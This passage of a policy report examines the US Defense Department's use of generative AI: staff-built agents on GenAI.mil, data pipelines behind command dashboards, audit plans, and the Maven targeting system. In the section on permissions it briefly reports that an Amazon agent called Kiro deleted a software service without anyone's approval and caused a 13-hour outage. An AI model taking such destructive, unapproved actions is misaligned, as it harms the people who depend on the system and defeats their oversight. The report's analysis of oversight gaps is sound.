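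ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative-AI portal in August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5), and Mazol said DoD would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). DoD had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while DoD wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. DoD then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled "illegal and baseless" in August.

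Staff build their own agents with Agent Designer, a Gemini tool introduced in spring 2026. They describe what they want in ordinary language and don't need to program. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says these agents can perform several steps, draw on various data sources and be shared with a team.

The largest published count, more than half a million agents, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool. DoD does not appear to have published that figure. An unnamed DoD official told Breaking Defense that staff had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). In the most formal statement, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), told Congress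 in May that the platform had deployed "over 60,000" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). By late June, CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" in a press release (2026). The counts may differ partly because some cover agents built and others cover agents deployed, but DoD has not explained the gap.

Usage figures are more informative. By mid-April, staff had run agents 1.1 million times, or about 11 times per agent. A few popular agents can account for thousands of sessions a week, so most of the others must have had very little use. The official also gave a current rate of about 180,000 sessions a week, which is lower than the average of more than 220,000 implied by 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks. Use had probably fallen after an initial rush of people trying the tool. The counts also don't separate agents that only draft text from those that can change records, which need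 far more supervision.

### Who checks the work

According to Vincent's source, one use OpenAI has in mind is filling in travel forms, which is close to what bots already do. The traveller can check the form, and a mistake means a late or wrong payment that someone can correct. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation will require. Breaking Defense notes that the user should review these drafts before submitting them. A reviewer who compares each sentence with its source can catch a false statement but may not notice a requirement that the draft leaves out. A commander could then approve a plan that the unit cannot supply.

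CDAO closed the separate GAMECHANGER application in June 2026 and began moving its search of more than 50,000 policy documents into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Wood and colleagues had liked GAMECHANGER because it left the reading to people. Staff can still open the documents, but they can now also get a summary from the model, and someone in a hurry may read only that.

Stanley also testified that agents giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" are replacing static manuals, but did not say whether a military lawyer reviews the answers. This use seems at odds with Michael's assurance a month later that GenAI.mil was for "the average employee" and not for people fighting a war. Mistakes here are more serious than mistakes about travel allowances, because a wrong answer about who is a lawful target could get people killed.

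Officials' favourite example is the report to Congress. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO data showing that the number of reports Congress requires from DoD rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Michael says a report that would take 200 staff hours now takes five. Another research official, Jacob Glassman, told a conference that he had a short-handed team use GenAI.mil for a report, and that about a week later the team called it its best in five years (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). Neither official named a report that outsiders could examine, and the praise for Glassman's report came from the team that produced it.

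Michael's figure of five hours leaves little time for checking. If a report contains 200 facts and each takes three minutes to verify, the checking alone takes ten hours. The total of 15 hours would still be far less than 200, so there is no good reason to skip the checks. The office that owns the report is the natural one to do them, although neither official described a procedure. Glassman also said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme, and some of them may have been able to recognise a wrong figure immediately. Congress may fund or cancel a programme because of an error that goes unnoticed.

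There is still a good case for giving these tools to nearly everyone. Manual work also produces plenty of errors, such as the copied fuel reports, and division staffs are short of people. Many staff already used chatbots privately, and without an approved service some would probably paste official documents into public ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reports that the military ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it for training. Using the tools for a first draft that a knowledgeable person will read anyway saves time and carries little risk.

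### The classification pilot

Deciding what must be secret is much harder to hand over to software. DoD has historically reserved original classification, the initial decision about how to protect information, for specially designated officials. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to start within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all such decisions. The order describes ACME as a suite of AI-aided tools, but DoD did not immediately say which models it would use, so it is unclear how much it will rely on agents.

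The manual system is bad enough to justify a trial. A government notice in August described outdated programs used by hundreds of officials, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At a minute a page, reading the backlog would occupy about 1,100 people for a year.

Over-classifying information may keep it from allies or units that need it, though a later review can release it, whereas under-classifying it can permanently expose a plan or a weapon's capability. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying, but that AI could make such mistakes faster. If a system wrongly lowered the protection on 0.1 percent of the backlog, it would expose 140,000 pages. Wallin also warned that an adversary can piece together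 a secret from declassified fragments. A tool that assesses one document at a time could miss this risk even if each assessment looked correct.

An "authoritative reference" could mean a searchable record of officials' decisions or a system whose output stands unless an official objects. DoD could let the software keep or raise protection on its own but require an official's approval to lower it. This would prevent most of the irreversible mistakes, but over-classification would shrink only as fast as officials could review proposals to lower protection.

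### Permissions, logs and error rates

DoD's public assurances about agents are mainly about security. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited the Impact Level 5 authorization as proof of "rigorous security controls". Such an authorization helps protect data, but it doesn't show that a draft is accurate. Michael compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, which staff can also misuse. Unlike a browser, though, an agent can misfile a receipt even when the employee has followed every rule. Breaking Defense also describes a civilian case in which an Amazon agent called Kiro, without needing anyone's permission, reportedly deleted a software service to upgrade it and caused a 13-hour outage.

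No public DoD-wide rule appears to specify which records an agent may change, what its log must contain or who must approve its actions, though internal rules may well exist. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy promised a playbook for building agents quickly and securely. Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026) is mandatory guidance, but from only one Air Force command. A 2026 national security memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence leaders 120 days to develop standard test methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

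GSA's experience with bots suggests that DoD will find it hard to oversee its agents. GSA never managed weekly log reviews for 119 bots, and DoD staff built more than 800 times as many agents in five weeks. An agent that only drafts text for the person who built it may need little supervision, but one that a team shares and that can write to a records system needs a named owner, limited permissions and someone to take it over when its builder changes jobs. Its log should record every tool request and result. Stanley said in September that DoD was reconsidering how it integrates agents. Training lags well behind use. By May, the department had trained just over 30,000 people, about one for every 40 users.

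DoD does not appear to have published an error rate for agents on any staff task. Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains in efficiency, any more than there were when word processors replaced typewriters. Errors are easier to count. If reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen drafts against their sources and found serious errors in 40, the true rate would probably be between 7 and 13 percent, which would give users some idea of how carefully to read the agents' drafts.

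## The data behind command dashboards

A command dashboard is a screen of totals, maps and coloured bars that software assembles from administrative records. An entry that a clerk, bot or agent makes for supply or accounting purposes can therefore reach a general who is deciding whether to attack or wait for more ammunition. By then several systems may have copied and converted the entry, and the general may have no way to see how old it is.

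### From record to dashboard

DoD's main store of such records is Advana, which grew out of a 2017 law requiring the department to make its business data easier to see and analyse. It held about 65.7 million gigabytes by May 2025, according to the DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The data come from 437 source systems, the databases in which military organisations record their daily work. CDAO runs Advana. DoD has recently renamed Advana the War Data Platform and CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

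A record reaches a dashboard in three steps. First, the source system sends it through an interface, a connection that may be a cloud service, a file transfer or an email. Advana then converts it to a common format, so that one depot's "on hand" and another's "qty" end up in the same column. Finally, a dashboard or a predictive model reads the converted table. Users build most of the interfaces by writing short programs, and CDAO says more than 10,000 people can manage them.

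Interface controls are automatic or manual procedures that make sure data arrive accurate, complete and on time. One such control, the validation check, tests incoming data against a rule, such as the permitted length, range or format of an entry.

### One missing file

A hypothetical command keeps one type of interceptor missile at three depots, which hold 500, 300 and 200. Each depot's system sends a stock file to Advana at 2 a.m. On Tuesday afternoon the second depot issues 120 missiles to a ship, and a clerk correctly lowers its recorded stock to 180. That night the depot's file doesn't arrive, because an administrator has renamed the folder where Advana looks for it.

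The dashboard adds up the latest figure it has for each depot. For the second depot that is still 300, so on Wednesday morning the commander sees 1,000 missiles when there are 880. If the command expects to fire 25 a day, the stock appears to last 40 days but will last about 35. If resupply takes 38 days, the commander will think there is a two-day margin, but the missiles will run out almost three days before the ship arrives.

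A validation check could catch the missing file when Advana loads the night's files. It has to compare what arrived with what was expected, which is three files dated within the last 24 hours. Checking the format would not help, because the old 300 is a valid number and there is no new file to test. The check would find only two files, label the second depot's stock as a day old and alert the depot, which could resend the file before the commander's morning briefing.

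Part of a file can also go missing. Suppose the second depot reports its two buildings on separate lines, with 100 missiles in one and 80 in the other, and the transfer breaks off after the first line. The dashboard would then show 800. The depot can guard against this by sending a control total with the file, in this case two lines and 180 missiles. The receiving program counts the lines, adds up the missiles, and rejects the file if either figure differs.

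Neither check would help if the clerk had never entered the 120 missiles. The depot's own system would hold the wrong number and Advana would receive an exact copy, much as a battalion passes on a platoon's "No change". To find the mistake, someone would have to reconcile the record with independent evidence, such as a physical count or the ship's receipt.

DoD's Munitions Readiness Initiative is a real tool much like the invented dashboard. It combines 37 data sources to show senior leaders the munitions stocks of all the services. The blog post *GAO Looks at Munitions Shortfall* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes GAO's account of the tool's origins. Officials used to request figures from each service by hand, and assembling a worldwide total could take several days. In 2022 a memorandum directed senior leaders to use the new tool instead of the services' own systems.

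GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that DoD had not regularly reconciled the tool with the services' records. Diana Moldafsky, a GAO director, said that the checks happened "on a really ad hoc basis" and that GAO had found a few discrepancies, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO calls for broad munitions plan, better data management from Pentagon* (2026). She declined to give examples, so their size is unclear. DoD also lacked a data management plan, which would explain how the tool combines its sources. Without one, an officer who doubts a total will struggle to find out what it includes.

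The tool is still much better than waiting days. But the manual requests probably had one advantage, because someone in each service had to look at the number before sending it. Regular reconciliation would restore that check. DoD mostly accepted GAO's recommendations, though it persuaded GAO that DoD's acquisition office should lead the data plan instead of CDAO. In a separate review of Army ammunition held by contractors, GAO recommended that the Army specify what it reconciles, including serial numbers, condition and quantity.

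### The Advana audit

The inspector general's auditors examined Advana's interfaces between July 2024 and November 2025 and published their report in May 2026. They left out 50 financial systems, which accounting firms audit every year, and concentrated on the other 387. They tested 20 controls from a federal security standard, NIST Special Publication 800-53, looking at Advana as a whole for 16 of them. For the other four, they also examined three source systems closely: the Safety-Integrated Risk Information System, Hypori Halo and the Global Decision Support System. The auditors chose these systems partly for how many records they held and how often people used them.

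The auditors rated 15 of the 20 controls effective, but ten of those 15 only require an organisation to have policies and procedures on a subject, such as access or risk assessment. The other ten controls have more specific requirements, and five of them failed. Those five concerned user accounts, agreements between systems, checks on incoming data, error messages, and how the office handles and keeps information.

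Seventy-eight of the 387 systems, or 20 percent, were feeding Advana without a data-sharing agreement. Under such an agreement, CDAO must verify that data arrived complete and report errors, and the source system's owner must correct faults and resend the data. The Global Decision Support System had been connected for almost three years before it got an agreement, during the audit. Without an agreement, the invented depot and CDAO could each assume that the other was checking the folder.

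Access records were worse. Advana had 29 privileged users who could change interface settings or affect how data moved, and 26 of their access forms did not properly support that access. Some forms had more than one fault: 23 lacked a required signature, five justified only ordinary access, and 14 were for contractors whose access dates had expired, in one case in May 2019. The auditors did not test whether anyone had extended the contractors' access by other means, so the forms show poor record-keeping but do not prove that any contractor should have been locked out.

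The remaining findings are the most relevant to the missing missile file. CDAO ran validation checks on financial data but left users and system owners to arrange checks on all other data. Users of all three systems that the auditors examined closely had written their own checks, but the auditors warned that other users may not have. Advana generated an error message when a transfer failed, but source-system owners received it only if they had signed up for notices. The sign-up instructions were on a help page, and CDAO had not told the owners about them. The owners of at least one system were not receiving notices.

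These findings are evidence of missing safeguards, but the auditors did not estimate how much of the data is wrong. Nor did they check the accuracy of records in the source systems or of Advana's output. They also found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using the non-financial data, which makes it harder to argue that faulty interfaces are already distorting major decisions. The auditors responded that some of these decisions, such as those on munitions and the time needed to refill stocks, affect the whole department. That is a good enough reason to fix the interfaces, since checking that three files arrived takes very little effort and a mistake about missiles could be serious.

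### CDAO's reply

CDAO officials said they had not thought the federal standard required these controls for every connection in a system as large and complicated as Advana. They blamed the missing agreements and weak access management on staff shortages and high turnover. The auditors replied that DoD's rules make no exception for large or complicated systems. If a control costs too much, CDAO may leave it out, but it should record that it accepts the risk and tell users.

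The audit made 12 recommendations. CDAO's parent office replied on its behalf, and the auditors considered 10 of the recommendations unresolved because the reply either rejected them or did not fully address them.

| Recommendation | CDAO's reply | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreements with the 78 systems | Disagreed; it wants fewer agreements, for unusual cases only | Unresolved |
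| Review agreements periodically | Redacted | Unresolved |
| Review privileged users and correct their forms | Agreed; it already reviews them monthly and annually | Unresolved |
| Process access forms according to policy | Agreed; it has automated the process | Resolved |
| Review ordinary accounts periodically | Agreed; it has updated its policy | Resolved |
| Remove contractors who no longer need privileged access | Agreed; monthly reviews do this | Unresolved |
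| Require current expiry dates on contractors' forms | Agreed in principle; access rules are more complex than this | Unresolved |
| Disable expired contractor accounts automatically | Agreed; it already does so | Unresolved |
| Develop validation checks with system owners | Disagreed; this is the job of users and system owners | Unresolved |
| Notify system owners of errors automatically | Disagreed; notices go to whoever manages the interface | Unresolved |
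| Apply the federal controls or document the risk | Agreed; it can inform interface builders better | Unresolved |
| Tell users which controls are missing and display a warning banner | Disagreed; checking source data is beyond Advana's scope | Unresolved |

"Resolved" means only that the auditors accepted the plan, and they will close those two recommendations once they have verified the work. CDAO also complained that the access forms were four years old and predated its current procedures. That may explain the missing signatures, but CDAO's reply did not settle the auditors' questions about whether the current reviews cover contractors and when automatic disabling began.

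The deeper disagreement is about what Advana is for. CDAO regards it as a set of tools that people across DoD use to connect to data and analyse them, and says that anyone who expects ready-checked data has misunderstood the program. On this view, the source system's specialists supply the quality rules and the user who builds a connection applies them. This makes a good deal of sense, because only someone who knows the depot can judge whether 180 missiles is plausible, and CDAO could hardly write such rules for 387 systems.

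But checking whether last night's file arrived requires no knowledge of missiles. CDAO could offer that check for every regular feed, as it already offers checks for financial data. Its preferred arrangement also relies heavily on the user who built the connection. If that person has changed jobs, an error notice may go to someone who can't fix the problem, while the depot that could resend the file isn't notified.

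CDAO's refusal to display a warning is harder to defend, because in the same reply it acknowledged that "every major DoD data source system contains inaccurate or incomplete data". The auditors pointed out that a decision-maker looking at Advana may not know this, and Advana's own web page promotes it as a reliable source. People would probably stop reading a permanent banner, because it would be equally true of every page. The dashboard could instead show a date beside each total and the number of sources that had failed to report, so that the commander in the invented example would know to telephone the second depot.

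### The plan for a clean financial audit

Advana's financial connections get closer attention than the rest, and DoD is now relying on them to pass its audit. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 the platform received a clean opinion on its financial controls. DoD has never received a clean opinion on its financial statements, which would mean that auditors consider them a fair account of its money and property. It failed its audit for the ninth year running in November 2026, and the law requires it to pass by the end of 2028.

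These audits are useful to commanders because they require people to count assets. Khan (2026) says in *DOD Financial Management*, testimony for GAO, that inventory work for the audits uncovered more than $16 billion in assets that DoD had not been tracking between fiscal 2019 and 2023. DoD's finance chief also credited the audit with helping the Defense Logistics Agency fill about 59,000 backorders. GAO estimates that linking data in Advana saved at least $5.5 billion in improper payments from 2020 to June 2023.

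Auditors can test accounts in two ways. If an organisation has good internal controls, such as separate people to enter and approve payments, auditors can test those controls and then examine relatively few transactions. If the controls are poor, they must trace many more balances back to contracts, receipts and physical counts, which they call substantive testing. DoD spent years trying to fix its controls so that auditors could rely on them. Under the plan it announced in early 2026, it will concentrate on finding evidence for the largest items in its accounts, by testing large samples manually and using AI tools where they help.

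DoD is copying data from its financial management systems into Advana, mainly because repairing the systems would take too long. It has about 149 of them, some running on 50-year-old code. Jules Hurst, the chief financial officer, said that DoD could not repair and modernise them all in two years, and that trying to do so could delay the audit (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). One of Hurst's deputies said that 70 critical systems hold most of the financial data. Software from Databricks loads these data, and Palantir's Foundry then checks that each transaction has moved accurately from one system to the next.

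DoD is also using AI tools from Palantir and xAI to automate reconciliations and documentation, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Software might match a $40,000 payment with its contract, invoice and delivery receipt, and send a person only the payments it can't match. This could save a lot of searching, but the software could also pair the payment with the receipt for a different $40,000 order, so accountants need to check some of the matches too.

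Hurst calls passing the audit "ultimately a time problem" and says AI lets auditors test more data. DoD's size is less of an obstacle to sampling than it seems. If auditors draw 299 payments at random and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of payments are wrong (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), whether there are a hundred thousand payments or a hundred million. In practice, they need separate samples for different kinds of transactions and property, and larger samples if they find errors.

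However, a sample can't include a payment that is missing from the list. The inspector general reported in 2025 that DoD did not maintain a complete population of transactions, and in 2024 had listed 2,000 interfaces as one of the complications of its systems. Moving data into Advana doesn't recover an entry that a source system or an interface has lost. Payment data therefore need the same completeness checks that would catch a missing missile file.

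DoD is also reorganising the audit. A new task force coordinates the work centrally, and the department will reduce 25 separate audit opinions to eight. From fiscal 2027 an accounting firm will conduct the department-wide audit in place of the inspector general. Hurst expects the firm's tools to speed up testing. DoD plans to get a clean opinion in fiscal 2027 on its combined working capital fund, which covers business-like activities such as supply and transport, and a clean opinion on the whole department a year later.

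Hurst said that 14 of the 25 units had passed in fiscal 2026, up from 11, and that for the first time a majority of DoD's assets, about 56 percent, had clean opinions. The 56 percent figure is partly a forecast, because it includes opinions that DoD expected in January and February 2027 (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets*, 2026).

### GAO's questions about the plan

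GAO accepts that the plan may work and would welcome a clean audit opinion, but it worries most that DoD will put off repairing its controls for at least two years. In 2024 the inspector general identified 17 weaknesses serious enough to prevent auditors from reaching a conclusion, and by fiscal 2025 DoD had resolved one. Khan asks how the new plan will deal with the rest, and how it will help get DoD's financial management off GAO's list of high-risk programmes, where it has been since 1995.

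DoD may also be unable to find enough trained people. The Marine Corps is the only military service with a clean audit opinion, which it first earned in fiscal 2023 through substantive testing. Over two years, its auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, though the Marine Corps holds just over 1 percent of DoD's assets. AI may speed up document matching, but someone still has to visit a warehouse and count the ammunition. DoD expects to spend $1.7 billion to support the audit in fiscal 2027.

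Publishing fewer separate financial statements may make problems less visible. For example, the Army's working capital fund will no longer publish its own, so Congress will find it harder to see whether the fund has improved. DoD officials say they will develop performance indicators. These would help if they covered individual organisations and the repair of controls as well as progress towards the audit opinion.

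Khan also warns that a fixed deadline may tempt people to cut corners and may draw attention away from fraud. DoD has been unable to prove that all its recorded inventory exists, so it may not notice when someone steals part of it. An AI tool that finds a matching document for every balance won't necessarily help, since a dishonest supplier can provide documents too.

GAO's last question is what happens after 2028. The Marine Corps has now passed its audit three times, but its auditors still report seven serious weaknesses, three of them in its IT systems. Hurst says DoD wants to fix its weaknesses in the long term. Until it fixes them, staff may be able to prove how many missiles a depot held when the financial year ended on 30 September, but still give a commander the wrong number in October.

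## Decision support for targeting and planning

US forces now use the Maven Smart System for much of the preparation that goes into choosing targets. The system, built by Palantir, is DoD's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence and managing targeting. It does many different jobs, and each needs its own evidence of reliability.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a detailed public account of the platform, based on DoD demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. It explains what users can do with each function but gives no figures for how often the software is right.

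### One target, step by step

Maven can help find an enemy rocket launcher only if a sensor covers the spot where it stands, and people decide where to send the drones. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Relevant data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. DoD does not appear to have published a list of the sources or how long data from each usually takes to reach the screen. Even a short delay matters if the launcher can drive away in ten minutes.

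Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The volume of images makes some automation unavoidable. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. A vision model typically gives each object a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score for a box to appear. A lower threshold catches more launchers, but it also marks more lorries and gives the analyst more boxes to check.

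An analyst confirms or rejects each label. The software's accuracy depends heavily on conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers of the army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its rate fell to around 30 percent or lower in snow. The models may have improved since, but DoD does not appear to have published newer figures. Soldiers interviewed for *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study of Maven's development, had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. These soldiers had used the software in repeated exercises and knew what normal results looked like, but a new user might not notice the change.

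The analyst next looks for other intelligence about the object in the box. Radar might show a vehicle in the same place, and someone on an intercepted call might mention rockets. Maven puts all of this on one map. Before, analysts had to consult separate systems and even carry printouts between terminals. The analyst still has to judge whether the reports describe the same vehicle. Three symbols on a map look like three independent pieces of evidence, even if two come from the same drone flight. Public descriptions don't explain how Maven treats duplicate or contradictory reports.

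A detection becomes a target only when someone nominates it. In the army exercises that Probasco studied, staff identified and located objects, narrowed them down to lawful targets and put those in order of priority. Maven provided "target prioritisation" in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. It is unclear whether a launcher would rank highly because it is dangerous, may soon move or is easy to hit. A ranked list goes beyond the information in the yellow box by recommending some targets over others, and an analyst with time for ten targets will probably look at the top ten.

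The software also proposes and ranks ways to strike the target. In DoD's demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. For the launcher, Maven might rank a rocket battery above an armed drone because the battery can strike in four minutes and the drone needs seven. If the launcher will probably stay for ten minutes, both are fast enough, and the drone's smaller warhead may be the better choice next to an occupied warehouse. A person chooses which option to use. DoD has not made clear whether the ranking considers the size of the explosion or the number of missiles left. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said the war had shown a need for better information about munitions stocks (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

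To estimate the harm to civilians, staff need to know what area the weapon would damage, which buildings are inside it and how many people are likely to be in them at the time of the strike. The last is often the hardest to establish, because a satellite image shows the warehouse roof but not who is underneath. Maven displays information about civilian populations in the same interface as the military data. The six capabilities that CSIS lists from Palantir's documents do not include civilian-harm estimation, but the list is not exhaustive, so Maven may calculate the estimate, import it from another tool or leave it to specialists. By November 2026 Palantir was promoting its focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). That pitch would be easier to judge if the company or DoD explained how Maven handles the estimate.

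Maven then sends the request up the chain of command. An officer with the necessary authority approves or refuses it, and a user can order the strike from the same interface. Public accounts don't include how long approvers spend on each request or how often they refuse one, and both figures would help show whether approval is a real check.

After a strike, staff use drones and other sensors to see what it did, and Maven can store their damage assessments. An analyst can recognise a burnt-out launcher fairly easily, but may have no way to see people killed inside a warehouse. The assessments would be most useful if someone compared them with the estimates made before the strike. If staff had expected no civilian harm from 100 strikes and investigators later found it in five, the staff would know their estimates were too optimistic. DoD has not said publicly whether it makes this comparison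 in Maven.

### The language models inside Maven

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One part of the platform lets users work with documents they upload. Another provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools, and a third lets staff build functions based on a language model without writing code. An analyst might ask which launchers moved overnight, and the model could search thousands of detections for a pattern. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

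Language models do clerical work in Maven too. US officers may share intelligence with allies only under disclosure rules, and getting permission is notoriously slow. Maven tracks these requests, and a language model helps staff search the policies. A wrong answer could expose a secret or keep a warning from an ally.

Until 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, sitting "on top" of existing software with no connection that would let it fire a weapon. This is reassuring about accidental launches, but the model can still influence a strike. If its summary of five reports about the warehouse leaves out the one that mentions workers, the person who orders the strike may never learn about them.

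DoD replaced Claude after its contract dispute with Anthropic. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld the department's blacklisting of Anthropic, in a separate case from the one the company won in August (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that Maven had switched to other models "months ago". He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

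Michael called DoD's reliance on a single model a mistake, and he was right that it left the department exposed if the supplier fell behind or withdrew. But users' preferences are poor evidence of accuracy. A fast summary is not much use if it leaves out the workers. DoD has to retest each replacement model on every task the model does in Maven, and the department does not appear to have published any results.

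### From pilot project to permanent programme

DoD set up the original Project Maven team in 2017 under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had been recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and found a willing partner in the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, beginning in late 2020. Soldiers started with simple simulations and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, and engineers sat beside the soldiers to teach them the software and collect complaints. At least 21 companies took part,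 sometimes competing on the same task. One soldier initially thought the technology didn't work, but Probasco reports that such opinions changed with experience.

In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field (Albon (2024), *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, DoD raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with a formal place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The memo also moved oversight of the system to CDAO. For fiscal 2027, DoD requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing strikes.

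*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. He linked the increase to the war with Iran, but the number of users was already growing at about that rate. Palantir says it had doubled every six months for over two years, and Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. At that pace, it would have had about 50,000 in January and 127,000 by late September. The war may have made Maven better known and more urgently needed, but these figures don't show that it sped up adoption. They also don't distinguish people who nominate targets from people who occasionally view a map.

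The Marine Corps has gone furthest in giving its people access to Maven. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that authorised staff at every level of the commands covered have been able to get an account since 1 October 2026. The service had already added a new AI tool for operational reporting in June (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Many of these users will lack the 18th Airborne Corps's years of practice, so training becomes more important as access grows.

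Maven is also spreading into the administrative work behind operations, including logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. He admits that DoD is much better at the tactical uses than at connecting supply data back to manufacturers. Linking supply data to targeting could keep a targeting cell from planning strikes with missiles that a depot no longer has. But it also exposes targeting to the weaknesses of administrative records. If a depot's file fails to arrive, Maven could recommend a missile that a ship has already taken.

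CDAO runs Maven, a system that more and more of the department depends on. Experts have urged CDAO to publish as much about its work as it did before it was recently renamed (Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). For Maven, the most useful additions would be current accuracy results and a breakdown of users by task.

### The claim of 20 people instead of 2,000

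Supporters of Maven argue that it makes targeting faster, needs fewer staff and gives commanders a fuller picture. Their best-known evidence is that about 20 people using Maven matched the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of about 2,000. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance repeats this as "only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000", and CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

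The claim comes from a short passage in Probasco's study. According to the passage, the 18th Airborne Corps had shown that its cell of "roughly 20 people" could match the performance of the Iraq cell, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history and had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Probasco doesn't define performance there or give the number of targets, the time taken or the errors made. The study was about how the army developed the software, and it left out operational details because the system was in use. Its evidence came mainly from interviews, along with a visit to one development exercise.

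The two numbers may not count the same people. The Iraq figure could include staff elsewhere who supplied the cell with intelligence, while the Maven figure covers only those in the cell and leaves out the companies that built and maintained the algorithms. An exercise is also easier than a war in which the enemy hides and civilians move around. Maven probably did save much labour, because searching images and passing requests between systems by hand takes many people. Even a cut from 2,000 staff to 200 would be a large saving, but this evidence is too weak to justify planning staffing around a hundredfold reduction.

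Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided that work, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

Cukor makes a more persuasive case for speed. He said that before these tools, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes of work and software cut the gathering from 97 minutes to seven, the staff would finish in ten minutes and still spend three minutes on analysis.

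Larger increases are harder to reconcile with that argument. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The combined 50-fold gain would cut the 100 minutes of work to two. That is less than the three minutes analysts used to spend on analysis alone, so either they would be doing less analysis or the software would be doing some of it. Cukor's percentages were rough, and the official may have been measuring something else, such as the number of targets a whole team can process. But CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" needs evidence at the higher speeds.

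A staff could instead use the time it saves to think more about each target. With gathering cut to seven minutes, an analyst could spend 30 minutes on the launcher and its surroundings and still finish in well under half the original time. Commanders decide whether to use the saved time to strike more targets or to examine each one more closely. In Iran, where US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, commanders used at least some of it to strike more targets.

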